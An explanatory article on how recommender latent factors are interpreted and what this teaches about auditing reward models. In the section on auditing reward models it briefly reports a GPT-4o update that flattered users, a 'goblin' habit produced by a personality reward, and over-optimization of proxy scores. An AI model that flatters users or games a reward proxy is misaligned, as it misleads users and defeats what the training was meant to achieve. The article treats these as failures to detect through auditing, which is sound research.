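# What the interpretation of recommender factors teaches about interpreting reward models

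## How do recommenders and reward models turn choices into vectors?

A recommender system is software that picks the items in a large catalogue that a particular person is likely to want, such as films on a streaming service. A reward model is a neural network that gives a single score to a response written by a language model. Developers train it on records of which of two responses people preferred. Both systems compress a large record of human choices into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and predict new choices by multiplying those vectors together.

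People have tried to work out what the numbers in recommenders stand for since the Netflix Prize, a public contest that began in 2006. Statisticians had met the same problem long before in factor analysis, the search for a few hidden variables behind many test scores. Attempts to interpret reward models are newer. How much of the older experience applies to them depends on how alike the two kinds of model are, so this section first explains how they work.

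### From a table of ratings to vectors

The raw material of a recommender is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, give a small example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
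| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

The task is to fill in the question marks. Users 1 and 2 gave the same ratings to items 2 and 3, and user 2 loved item 5, which is some reason to recommend item 5 to user 1. This is an example of collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the recorded choices of many people, without using any description of the items.

Real tables are huge and mostly empty. For its contest, Netflix released more than 100 million ratings of about 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). These ratings fill a little over one percent of the cells.

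Matrix factorization, the method that came to dominate the contest, approximates such a table as the product of two thin matrices, one with a row per user and one with a row per item. Both have only a few columns; Koren and colleagues mention 20 to 100. Each user u therefore has a short vector pᵤ, each item i has a short vector qᵢ, and the prediction is their dot product:

predicted rating = pᵤ · qᵢ

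With two columns, a user at (1.5, 0.4) and a film at (0.8, −0.5) have a dot product of 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Each coordinate is a latent factor. Engineers choose the number of factors and the fitting procedure sets their values, so no factor has a meaning in advance. The axes are not even unique, since rotating all the user and item vectors together leaves every prediction unchanged.

Much of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with the match between a person and a film. Some people are generous, and some films get good marks from nearly everyone. Koren and colleagues add offsets for this, so that the prediction becomes

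μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + pᵤ · qᵢ

where μ is the overall average, bᵢ the item's offset and bᵤ the user's. In their example the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less. The estimate before any question of taste is 3.9. The factors then have to explain only what is left over. A film's offset reflects how well people rate it and not how many people watched it, and that second quantity can still leak into the factors.

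Training starts from arbitrary vectors and corrects them one rating at a time. If e is the actual rating minus the predicted one, the update for the user is

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ)

and the update for the item mirrors it. The step size γ is small. The term with λ keeps the vectors short, a precaution known as regularization, without which the model would fit the quirks of the few ratings each person has left. Repeated over the whole dataset, these steps reduce the sum of squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty on the length of the vectors.

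The classical relative of this method is the singular value decomposition. It writes any complete table X as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of V, and Σ holds the non-negative singular values in descending order along its diagonal. Keeping only the k largest singular values gives the table closest to X, in squared error, that k factors can produce. A lecture handout from UC San Diego applies the same kind of approximation to a table of documents by words, where each factor serves as a topic. The decomposition is undefined for a ratings table with missing entries, and filling the gaps with guesses can distort the data. It also overfits, and Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) found in *BPR* that its rankings got worse as they added factors.

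### Learning from pairs

Most people never rate anything. They click, buy and watch, and a log of purchases contains no dislikes. A missing purchase may mean that the person rejected the item or that the person never came across it. Bayesian personalized ranking, the method that Rendle and colleagues introduced, gets around this by working with pairs. If user u bought item i and did not buy item j, the method assumes that u prefers i to j, and it models the probability of that preference as

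σ(pᵤ · qᵢ − pᵤ · qⱼ) = σ(pᵤ · (qᵢ − qⱼ))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(pᵤ · (qᵢ − qⱼ)), and training minimises its sum over many pairs, again with a penalty on the vectors' length. Any constant that belongs to the user, such as Joe's severity, cancels in the subtraction, but an item's offset, such as that of *Titanic*, would stay.

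The number of factors a recommender needs depends on its training loss as well as on people's tastes. Rendle and colleagues compared recommenders trained on the same Netflix sample of 10,000 users and 5,000 films. One with eight factors, trained on pairs of films, ranked films about as well as one with 128 factors, trained with a weighted squared error.

### Training a reward model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of adjusting a language model to what people like. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses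 more likely.

The reward model itself usually begins as a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Such a network computes a vector at every token (a word or piece of a word), and its last layer, the language-modelling head, converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. The usual conversion, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, is to remove this head and attach a layer with a single output. Write h for the hidden state at the last token, after the network has processed both prompt and response. The score is then

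r = w · h + b

The weight vector w is the reward direction. It has as many coordinates as h, often several thousand, and b is a constant.

To fit w, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. Each competitor i has a positive strength sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Writing each strength as an exponential, sᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

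P(i beats j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring response is chosen, and a gap of 3 means a 95 percent chance. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss for one comparison as −ln σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)), where h⁺ is the hidden state of the chosen response and h⁻ is that of the rejected one. The constant b cancels, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that any term that depends only on the prompt would too. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore do not fix how scores compare across prompts.

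Each training pair moves w along the difference h⁺ − h⁻, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the actual choice, so pairs the model ranks wrongly move w most. If the rest of the network is frozen, this is ordinary logistic regression on differences between hidden states. In practice, developers usually train some or all of the network too, so the hidden states change along with w.

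### What the score is for, and why anyone would audit it

The score changes what a language model writes. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal outcome of the final training step as a formula. If π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of response y to prompt x, the new probability is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y))

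where β sets how hard the training pushes. With β = 1, a response that scores 2 points above a rival has its odds against that rival multiplied by about 7.4. Small and systematic differences in score, repeated over millions of responses, become habits.

Two episodes at OpenAI show how odd the habits can be. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, rolled out in April 2025, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the primary signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". In the second episode, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit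 to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and two thirds of its mentions of goblins, but the habit also grew in training samples that did not use the personality.

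OpenAI found the cause after users and staff noticed the symptom. An audit of a reward model aims to find what raises the score before a language model learns to produce it. Interpreting w and h is one way to attempt this.

### A recommender with one averaged user

Set side by side, the two losses for a pair have the same form.

| | Pairwise recommender | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | User u took item i and not item j | An annotator chose one response over another |
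| Vector for the chooser | pᵤ, one for each user | w, one for everybody |
| Vector for the option | qᵢ, learned separately for each item | h, computed from the text |
| Loss | −ln σ(pᵤ · (qᵢ − qⱼ)) | −ln σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)) |

A standard reward model is thus formally a recommender with a single user, a composite of all the annotators, whose taste vector is w. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would justify the composite. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, independently from pair to pair. Under these assumptions, disagreement is random scatter around a common ranking. Real disagreement is more structured, because someone who likes brevity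 today will probably like it tomorrow. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes the same criticism of fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone.

Suppose that 60 percent of annotators always prefer the short answer and 40 percent always prefer the long one. The pooled data give the short answer a score lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The lead would be the same if every annotator picked the short answer 60 percent of the time, so the score doesn't show which kind of population produced it.

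*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on people with different preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the alternatives. This ranking ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so a mild preference held by 60 percent outweighs a passionate one held by 40 percent. An actual reward model only approximates this rule because its data and network are limited. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) extends the point to the language model, where the last training step moves probability towards responses with high Borda scores.

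How much accuracy is lost by using one ranking for all users depends on the domain. Rendle and colleagues measured how often a ranking of their Netflix sample placed a film the user had watched above one the user had not. No ranking shared by all users could exceed 0.8801, and even a simple personalised method beat that. Sorting the films by how often they occurred in the test data reached 0.8794, so the best possible shared ranking did barely better than sorting by popularity. These figures do not transfer to chatbot responses, where people may agree more, for instance on whether a piece of code runs.

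Some reward models represent users individually. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) factors a table P of users by items as P = WR, as a recommender would. The rows of R are a small set of shared reward functions, and W holds each user's weights for combining them. A handful of comparisons is enough to fit the weights for a new user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar method and adapts to an unknown user from a few dozen ranked pairs. In the simplest version of LoRe, where the shared functions are linear in the hidden state, each user has a personal reward direction, whereas the standard model has one direction, w, for all users.

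### Where the correspondence stops

A recommender learns what its items are like from the disagreements among its users. With only one user, the table of users' choices has one row, and a single number per item reproduces it perfectly, so a second coordinate in the item vectors would add nothing. A reward model also assigns one number to each response, yet its hidden state has thousands of coordinates, which must come from somewhere other than the comparisons.

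A reward model computes h from the words of the prompt and response, so it can score a response that nobody has ever compared. A recommender of the kind described above identifies a film only by a column number, so a new film has no useful vector until people have rated it. Reward models have to use the text because each response is compared so rarely. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public arenas that rank chatbots, where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. Statisticians solved a version of this problem in 1973 by predicting a competitor's strength from its known features. In a reward model, the hidden state h supplies the features, but it also encodes a great deal that has no bearing on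 preference.

Most of those features come from pretraining, when the original network learned from raw text. To test how this affects the scores, Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, the open model families of Meta and Google, to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words of individual achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words of love and friendship higher. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, with identical preference data and settings for both families. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through, and never closed. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more reduced it. In a further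 test, models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. The evidence covers only one-word answers and a few model families, but it shows that a value reflected in a reward model's scores does not necessarily come from the annotators.

The last difference is in how the predictions are used. Recommenders also influence the behaviour they predict, as Castells and Jannach note, but they choose from an existing catalogue. A language model in training can write anything, and the training rewards whatever scores well, including kinds of text that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Lambert calls the reward a proxy objective and warns of over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising but the quality people wanted does not. An error on items unlike any that annotators judged would do little harm in a film recommender, but in a reward model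 it may lead the language model to produce the wrongly scored text.

### Two tools for taking hidden states apart

Principal components summarise a large set of vectors. To find them for several thousand hidden states, an analyst subtracts the average state and looks for the direction along which the states vary most, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and a singular value decomposition of the centred table gives them as the columns of V. The procedure uses no information about which response won unless the analyst builds it in, for example by analysing the differences h⁺ − h⁻. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies the technique to preference data. A component with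 high variance may still add nothing to the score, as when the topic of the prompt dominates the first component of the hidden states but that component is perpendicular to w.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The list usually has more entries than the vector has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. An encoder computes an activation fⱼ for each entry j, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state h as c + Σ fⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is entry j's direction and c is a constant vector. Training trades off reconstruction error against the number of active entries. Researchers then try to name each entry, for example "apology" or "numbered list", from the texts on which it is active. Substituting the sum into w · h splits the score into one term per entry, fⱼ(w · dⱼ),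 plus a constant and a term for the part of h that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

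## Do a recommender's factors mean what people say they mean?

A factorization produces numbered factors, and people name them afterwards. They list the items with the highest and lowest values on a factor and look for a phrase that separates the two groups. A good name makes predictions easy to explain. A streaming service can tell a customer that it recommended a film because the film is quirky, but that explanation is true only if the factor measures quirkiness.

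### Names given by eye

Koren and colleagues drew a well-known map of this kind from the Netflix ratings, placing about thirty selected films by their values on the first two factors. The first factor runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Half Baked* and *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice* and *Moonstruck*. The second runs from quirky independent films that critics admired (*Punch-Drunk Love*) to formulaic mainstream films (*Armageddon*). The films in the corners of the map also fit these descriptions. *Kill Bill* is in the lowbrow, independent corner, and *The Sound of Music* is in the serious, female-led, mainstream corner.

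*Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* are close together on the map, although their styles are very different. Koren and colleagues explain that both are highly regarded classics by famous directors, and add that the third factor separates them. They may well be right, but if the two films had been far apart, the difference in style would have explained that equally well. Being able to explain the films' positions is therefore weak evidence that the factors' names are accurate.

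Takács, Pilászy and colleagues (2009), in *Scalable Collaborative Filtering Approaches for Large Recommender Systems*, arranged factors in a two-dimensional grid and labelled them all. They added a penalty to the training loss for differences between nearby cells, so that neighbouring factors would be similar. For each cell, they listed the films with the highest and lowest values and chose the expression that best described the contrast. Neighbouring cells with similar films shared a label. The labels included "Classic", "Western" and "Political protest". The team acknowledged that the procedure was subjective. Selke and Balke (2011), in *Extracting Features from Ratings*, quote other labels by the same team, including "Typical for men" and "NOT Monty Python".

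The grid for *The Matrix* shows how much room such labels leave for interpretation. The first film had lower values around the label "Legendary" than its two sequels, which is odd because it made the series famous. Takács and colleagues suggest that the sequels rely on the first film's success. If the first film had had higher values, the label would have seemed to fit without any explanation.

### Four objections and a test

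Selke and Balke found only anecdotes to support the common belief that factors correspond to features of films. They argued that asking more people to label the factors would not have helped, for four reasons. Factor models usually have between 10 and 100 dimensions, and nobody can picture a space of that size. Hindsight bias lets people find a plausible label for almost any dimension if they have enough time, which may be where "NOT Monty Python" came from. People who label freely also choose different words, so a study would need either many participants or participants trained to use a shared vocabulary. Finally, rotating the axes need not make the predictions worse, so a label may describe a direction that the fitting procedure reached by accident.

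Their remedy was to have people describe the films without seeing the coordinates. The descriptions use a fixed vocabulary and are written before the factors are computed, so nobody can adjust them to fit. An algorithm then checks whether the coordinates predict the descriptions.

For the descriptions they used genres from IMDb, the online film database. The ratings came from MovieLens 10M, a public dataset from a film recommendation site. After cleaning, it held nearly ten million ratings of 8,938 films by 69,878 people. Selke and Balke kept the 13 genres that covered at least 5 percent of the films. They then placed the films in coordinate spaces of 10, 50 and 100 dimensions using four methods:

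- ordinary matrix factorization
- the version with user and item offsets
- non-negative factorization, which allows no negative numbers, so that one factor cannot cancel another
- a baseline with no factor model in it

The baseline starts from the correlation between two films' ratings among people who rated both. It shrinks this correlation towards zero when few people rated both, and turns the result into a distance. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then finds coordinates that reproduce these distances as closely as possible. Factor models usually predict ratings better than methods based on neighbourhoods of similar films, so Selke and Balke expected the baseline to do far worse.

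For each genre, 14 classifiers learned from 40 percent of the films and predicted which of another 10 percent belonged to the genre, over 20 random splits. Two were support vector machines, which draw a boundary between the films in a genre and the rest; one was limited to a flat boundary, and the other could draw a curved one. The remaining twelve classified each film by a vote among the one, three or nine films nearest to it, under four definitions of distance.

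Plain accuracy would have been misleading. Only 5.2 percent of the films are war films, so a classifier that always answers "not war" is right 94.8 percent of the time. Selke and Balke therefore used a modified form of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − majority accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)

Majority accuracy is what a classifier achieves by always giving the more common answer. Kappa is thus the share of that simple rule's mistakes that the coordinates help to avoid. It is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for no improvement, and negative for something worse than the rule. These are the values for the classifier with the curved boundary in 100 dimensions:

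| Genre | Factorization | With offsets | Non-negative | Neighbourhood baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Drama | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Comedy | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Family | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Action | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Sci-Fi | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Romance | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| War | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
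| Mean of all 13 genres | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For horror, a kappa of 0.56 means that the error rate falls from about 10 percent to 4.4 percent. For war films it falls only from 5.2 to 4.9 percent, although Selke and Balke had expected much better results for such a clear-cut genre. The measure may be part of the reason, because if a film's position raised its chance of being a war film from 5 to 40 percent, "not war" would still be the best answer and kappa would stay at zero. But rarity can't explain the result for romance, since a quarter of the films are romances.

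Non-negative factors carried less information about genre than any other space in this test, although people often recommend them as easier to interpret. The baseline did about as well as the factor models overall. It scored lower with the curved boundary (0.17 against 0.25) but slightly higher when the classifiers used a vote among the nine nearest neighbours by ordinary distance (0.18 against 0.14). Ratings evidently contain information about genre, and a simple record of which films people rate alike preserves much of it. Finding genre in a factor model is therefore not evidence that the model has captured the tastes behind the ratings.

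A classifier could also combine all 100 coordinates. Its success with horror shows that horror films lie together in the space, but it would have done as well if no single coordinate was related to horror. Even that grouping was loose, since a classifier that copied the genre of the single nearest film had a negative kappa in every space. Selke and Balke concluded that the spaces do hold some meaning, but that the situation is "by far not as clear as claimed by the literature".

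### Predicting the factors from known attributes

Another way to avoid labelling by eye is to express each factor in terms of attributes that people already understand. Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues (2017), in *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering*, gathered genres, directors, keywords and plot devices for the films in a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings. If aᵢ is the list of attributes of film i, they trained one predictor fⱼ for each factor j, so that fⱼ(aᵢ) comes close to the film's value on that factor. Putting these predictions in place of the film's own vector gives what they call a shadow model:

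pᵤ · qᵢ = Σⱼ pᵤⱼ qᵢⱼ ≈ Σⱼ pᵤⱼ fⱼ(aᵢ)

The user's vector pᵤ is unchanged. The shadow model makes nearly the same recommendations, but its inputs are features like "science fiction" and "set in space".

Decision trees predicted better than linear formulas. With linear formulas, adding factors to the recommender made the shadow's ratings less like the original's, even though the average error on each factor shrank. Datta and colleagues suspect that the linear formulas share a small bias that adds up across factors. Accurate predictions of each factor did not guarantee accurate predictions of the recommendations, so both need checking.

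The shadow model is itself too complicated to read, so a second step measures how much each attribute matters to a recommendation. The influence of attribute k on the output m(a) is

E[m(a) − m(a with attribute k redrawn)]

where the new value comes at random from the values that all films have for that attribute, and everything else about the film stays fixed. Suppose the shadow model gives a horror film 4.0 stars for some user, and would give it 3.5 if it were not labelled horror. If a tenth of all films are horror, the redrawn film gets 0.1 × 4.0 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.55 stars on average, and the influence of "horror" is 0.45 stars. Redrawing one attribute at a time separates it from others that usually accompany it. The price is that some of the resulting films could hardly exist, such as a slasher film for small children.

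Ratings alone cannot confirm whether such an account of a real user's taste is right. Datta and colleagues therefore simulated users and gave each one a taste profile, a list of film attributes that raised or lowered the user's ratings. They trained a recommender on the simulated ratings, computed the influences, and scored from 0 to 1 how well these matched the true profile. For comparison, they also scored the influences against partly or completely random profiles.

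| Number of taste profiles | Factors in the recommender | Match with true profile | Match with part-random profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Fully random profiles scored about zero throughout, so the method always recovered something. With three kinds of taste in the population, true profiles scored clearly higher than partly wrong ones. With ten, the difference was so small that it was not significant in a sample of 20 (p = 0.1), but it was in a sample of 49 (p = 0.02). So an explanation that matches a person's real taste somewhat better than chance may match a partly wrong version of it almost as well.

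The problem probably lay more in the recommender than in the interpretation. When Datta and colleagues set the factors by hand to the true tastes, the same procedure recovered them perfectly. The trained recommender had not learned the tastes cleanly from the ratings. Giving it eight factors instead of three for the eight profiles helped only partly. Auditors of language models similarly plant a known bias and check whether an investigation finds it.

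### Building the names in

Some researchers tie the factors to words during training. *Towards Understanding Latent Factors and User Profiles* (Donkers, Loepp and Ziegler, 2016) describes a method in which a film's vector has to be a weighted combination of its tags, which are users' short descriptions of it, such as "dystopia" or "twist ending". The method then finds perpendicular directions in the space of tags and ranks them by importance. *Interactive Recommending with Tag-Enhanced Matrix Factorization (TagMF)*, by Loepp, Donkers and colleagues, found that this model's recommendations were at least as accurate as those from ordinary factorization in most of the settings tested. Two of the resulting factors had a strong positive link to "fantasy", but one, of which *The Wizard of Oz* was typical, had a negative link to "action", while the other, of which *Star Wars* was typical, had a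 positive one.

These readings look sensible, but they depend on the data and the choice of tags. In the 2016 version, the weights of "twist ending" and "classic" on the most important factor had the same sign (0.50 and 0.34). In the later version, which used a larger dataset and a somewhat different list of tags, their weights on the top factor had opposite signs (−0.36 and 0.47). A user who read both descriptions would get contradictory accounts of what matters most in films.

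Loepp and colleagues also tried the system on 46 people, who rated how transparent the recommendations were on a five-point scale. The average was 3.20 for ordinary factorization and 3.73 for the version in which people began by choosing tags. These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the recommendations, not whether the tags describe the factors correctly.

### Sparse autoencoders on recommenders

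Since 2025, several teams have applied sparse autoencoders to recommenders. The directions these autoencoders learn are less arbitrary than the recommender's original axes, but they still need names, which a language model now usually supplies.

In *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the vectors of two kinds of recommender, a matrix factorization and a neural network. A recommendation depends on the user's and the item's vectors together, so an autoencoder that rebuilds each vector closely can still change the rankings. They therefore added a loss term that compares the recommender's predictions before and after rebuilding. The rebuilt vectors gave rather different top-30 lists without this term, but weighting it too heavily made the autoencoders' entries less coherent.

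GPT-4.5 named each entry from the items that activated it most. Arviv and colleagues then measured purity, the share of an entry's top items that carry the matching genre. For the matrix factorization of MovieLens films, the comedy and horror entries were 100 percent pure in the top 50. The crime entry's purity fell from 80 percent in the top 10 to 52 percent in the top 50. Another entry responded to popular films of any genre.

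High purity is more impressive for a rare genre than for a common one. In the neural recommender, 65 percent of the top 50 films for the drama entry were dramas. More than half of the films in Selke and Balke's larger MovieLens collection were dramas, so if the smaller one is similar, a random list would have done nearly as well. The 100 percent purity for horror is more impressive because only a tenth of the films were horror. Another problem is that the language model chose each name after seeing an entry's top items, and the purity score then used top items again. Selke and Balke's rule of fixing the descriptions first applies as much to machine labelers as to human ones.

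In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) used Amazon's fashion products and a list of 50 entries. They asked a language model to name the entries and also scored each one by how close together its most active products lie in the recommender's space. One entry had a clear label, women's apparel, but almost the lowest score. Its products shared a category, but the recommender did not represent them as similar.

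They then tested whether six entries linked to women's products, including this one, affect what people see. For 50 users, they scaled the entries' activations and measured the share of women's products in each user's top 50. The average share rose from 53 to 54 percent when they multiplied the activations by 1.5 and fell to 52 percent when they halved them, a change of about one product for every two users. Stronger scaling moved the share further in the same directions. But the experiment had no control, such as scaling six other entries, so it doesn't show that these six affect the share more than others would. Even if they do, they control very little of the pattern their label seems to describe.

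The most thorough test comes from Amazon. In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) first built a dataset for which they knew the right answer. They defined 75 kinds of shopper, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", gave each of 100,000 artificial customers a mixture of two to six kinds, and had a language model write the purchase histories. Each customer's vector was the average of the vectors of the products they bought. A method counted as recovering a kind of shopper if one of its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the true direction.

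Sparse autoencoders recovered most of the 75 kinds however far the researchers compressed the vectors. Principal components recovered at most 9 percent, because they must be perpendicular and the true directions were not. K-means, a much older method that sorts customers into clusters and uses the cluster centres as directions, recovered about 80 percent. When the vectors came from a trained neural recommender, the autoencoder found 73 of the 75 kinds and K-means found about half.

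An autoencoder can recover the right directions and still have entries that don't each mean one thing. The typical entry's activation correlated at only about 0.35 with the kind of shopper it matched best. The autoencoder had split single kinds across several entries, and merging entries with similar directions raised the correlation to about 0.70. An analyst who named each entry separately would therefore give several names to one kind of shopper. The method also assumes that customers' behaviour is a mixture of a few kinds, which was true of the artificial customers but may not be true of real ones.

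Kozaczuk and colleagues tested the names on real customers, using purchases by 5,027 Americans who had also reported life events in a survey. A language model named each entry based on the purchase histories of the customers who activated it most. Given a query such as "new parent", a second model picked the relevant entries by name, and the system ranked customers by how active those entries were. The researchers then checked the survey to see who had become a parent or moved house. Customers at the top of the autoencoder's rankings had experienced the event 5.3 times as often as customers in general, compared with 4.3 times for K-means and 2.1 times for a method that compared text summaries of purchases with the query. This is better evidence than purity because it tests the names against survey answers that played no part in choosing them.

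On MovieLens the advantage disappeared. The autoencoder and K-means were equally good at finding the audience for a described type of film, just as the neighbourhood baseline had done about as well as the factor models in 2011. But the two methods divided the same users' vectors along different directions. For the audience of the *Jurassic Park* films, the top five K-means features were all types of comedy, while the autoencoder's top five were a thriller, an action, a comedy, a sequel and a science-fiction feature. Both sets described the same user behaviour, and the success of the searches gave no reason to prefer one description to the other.

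## Why can the factors be rotated without changing a prediction?

The two sets of labels for the *Jurassic Park* audience could work equally well because a factor model's predictions depend only on the positions of the user and item vectors relative to one another, not on the axes used to describe them. Similarly, rotating the grid on a city map by 30 degrees changes every grid reference but no distance. A factor is like one axis of that grid, so its name means little if the axis could just as well have pointed in another direction.

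### The algebra

Put the user vectors in the rows of a matrix P and the item vectors in the rows of a matrix Q, so that PQᵀ is the table of predictions. Let A be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per factor, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace P by PA and Q by Q(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The new predictions are

PA(Q(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = PAA⁻¹Qᵀ = PQᵀ

and they are identical to the old ones, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either version. With k factors, A contains k² numbers. In a model with 50 factors, the ratings therefore leave 2,500 numbers undetermined. Stark (2015), in *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems*, gives this derivation and concludes that it severely limits what anyone can infer about users from the geometry of their vectors.

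If A is a rotation, (A⁻¹)ᵀ is the same as A, and the user and item vectors turn together. Take a user at (1, 2) and a film at (3, 1), and turn the axes by 45 degrees:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, original axes | 1 | 2 | |
| Film, original axes | 3 | 1 | |
| Contribution | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| User, turned axes | 2.12 | 0.71 | |
| Film, turned axes | 2.83 | −1.41 | |
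| Contribution | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The second factor adds 2 stars to the rating with the original axes but subtracts 1 star with the turned axes. If an analyst had called this factor "quirky" in both versions, they would say with the original axes that the user will like the film partly because of its quirkiness, and with the turned axes that the user will like it despite its score on that factor. As the axes turn through all possible angles, the first factor's contribution to this rating ranges from about −1.04 to 6.04 stars.

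If we stretch the factors by multiplying every user's first coordinate by 10 and dividing every film's by 10, the user moves to (10, 2) and the film to (0.3, 1). The contributions are still 3 and 2, but the vectors have new lengths and directions. Stretching therefore preserves how much each factor contributes but changes the similarities among films, while rotation does the opposite. Every invertible matrix combines rotations or reflections with a stretch along the axes, so in general the factors can be both rotated and stretched without changing a prediction.

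### What a penalty fixes

Regularization, the penalty that keeps the vectors short, can remove part of this freedom. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) shows which part it removes in linear autoencoders, which are networks that compress a vector with one matrix and rebuild it with another. The same reasoning applies to matrix factorization. In the table, ‖P‖² is the sum of the squared entries of P.

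| Penalty added to the squared error | What remains free |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible A |
| λ‖PQᵀ‖², on the product | Any invertible A |
| λ(‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²), on each matrix separately | Rotations and reflections |
| Separate, with a different λ for each factor | The sign of each factor |

A penalty on the product cannot restrict the choice of A, because A does not change the product. Separate penalties on the user and film vectors do change when a factor is stretched. Suppose that the users' values on one factor have squares that sum to 100, and the films' values have squares that sum to 1. The penalty for this factor is 101λ. Dividing the users' values by √10 and multiplying the films' by √10 makes both sums 10, which lowers the penalty to 20λ, the minimum that stretching can reach. But a rotation does not change the length of any vector, so it does not change the penalty. The recommenders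 that Koren and colleagues describe penalise the user and item vectors separately, so their axes can still be rotated. With 50 factors, a rotation has 1,225 free angles.

Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, studied the case in the last row of the table, where each factor has its own penalty weight. The loss is lowest when the factor with the lightest penalty lies along the direction of greatest variance, the factor with the next lightest along the direction of second greatest variance, and so on. This determines the axes in principle, but ordinary training finds the right subspace quickly and then turns towards the right axes very slowly, along a narrow, almost flat valley in the loss.

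The axes turn more slowly when the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the loss is larger. Under a formula derived by Bao and colleagues, this ratio is at least 583 for ten factors with variances 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and at least 6,173 for twenty factors with variances from 20 down to 1. The error barely changes while the axes turn, so a developer who watched only the error would stop too early. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, adding a correction for rotation to each training step made the axes turn much faster.

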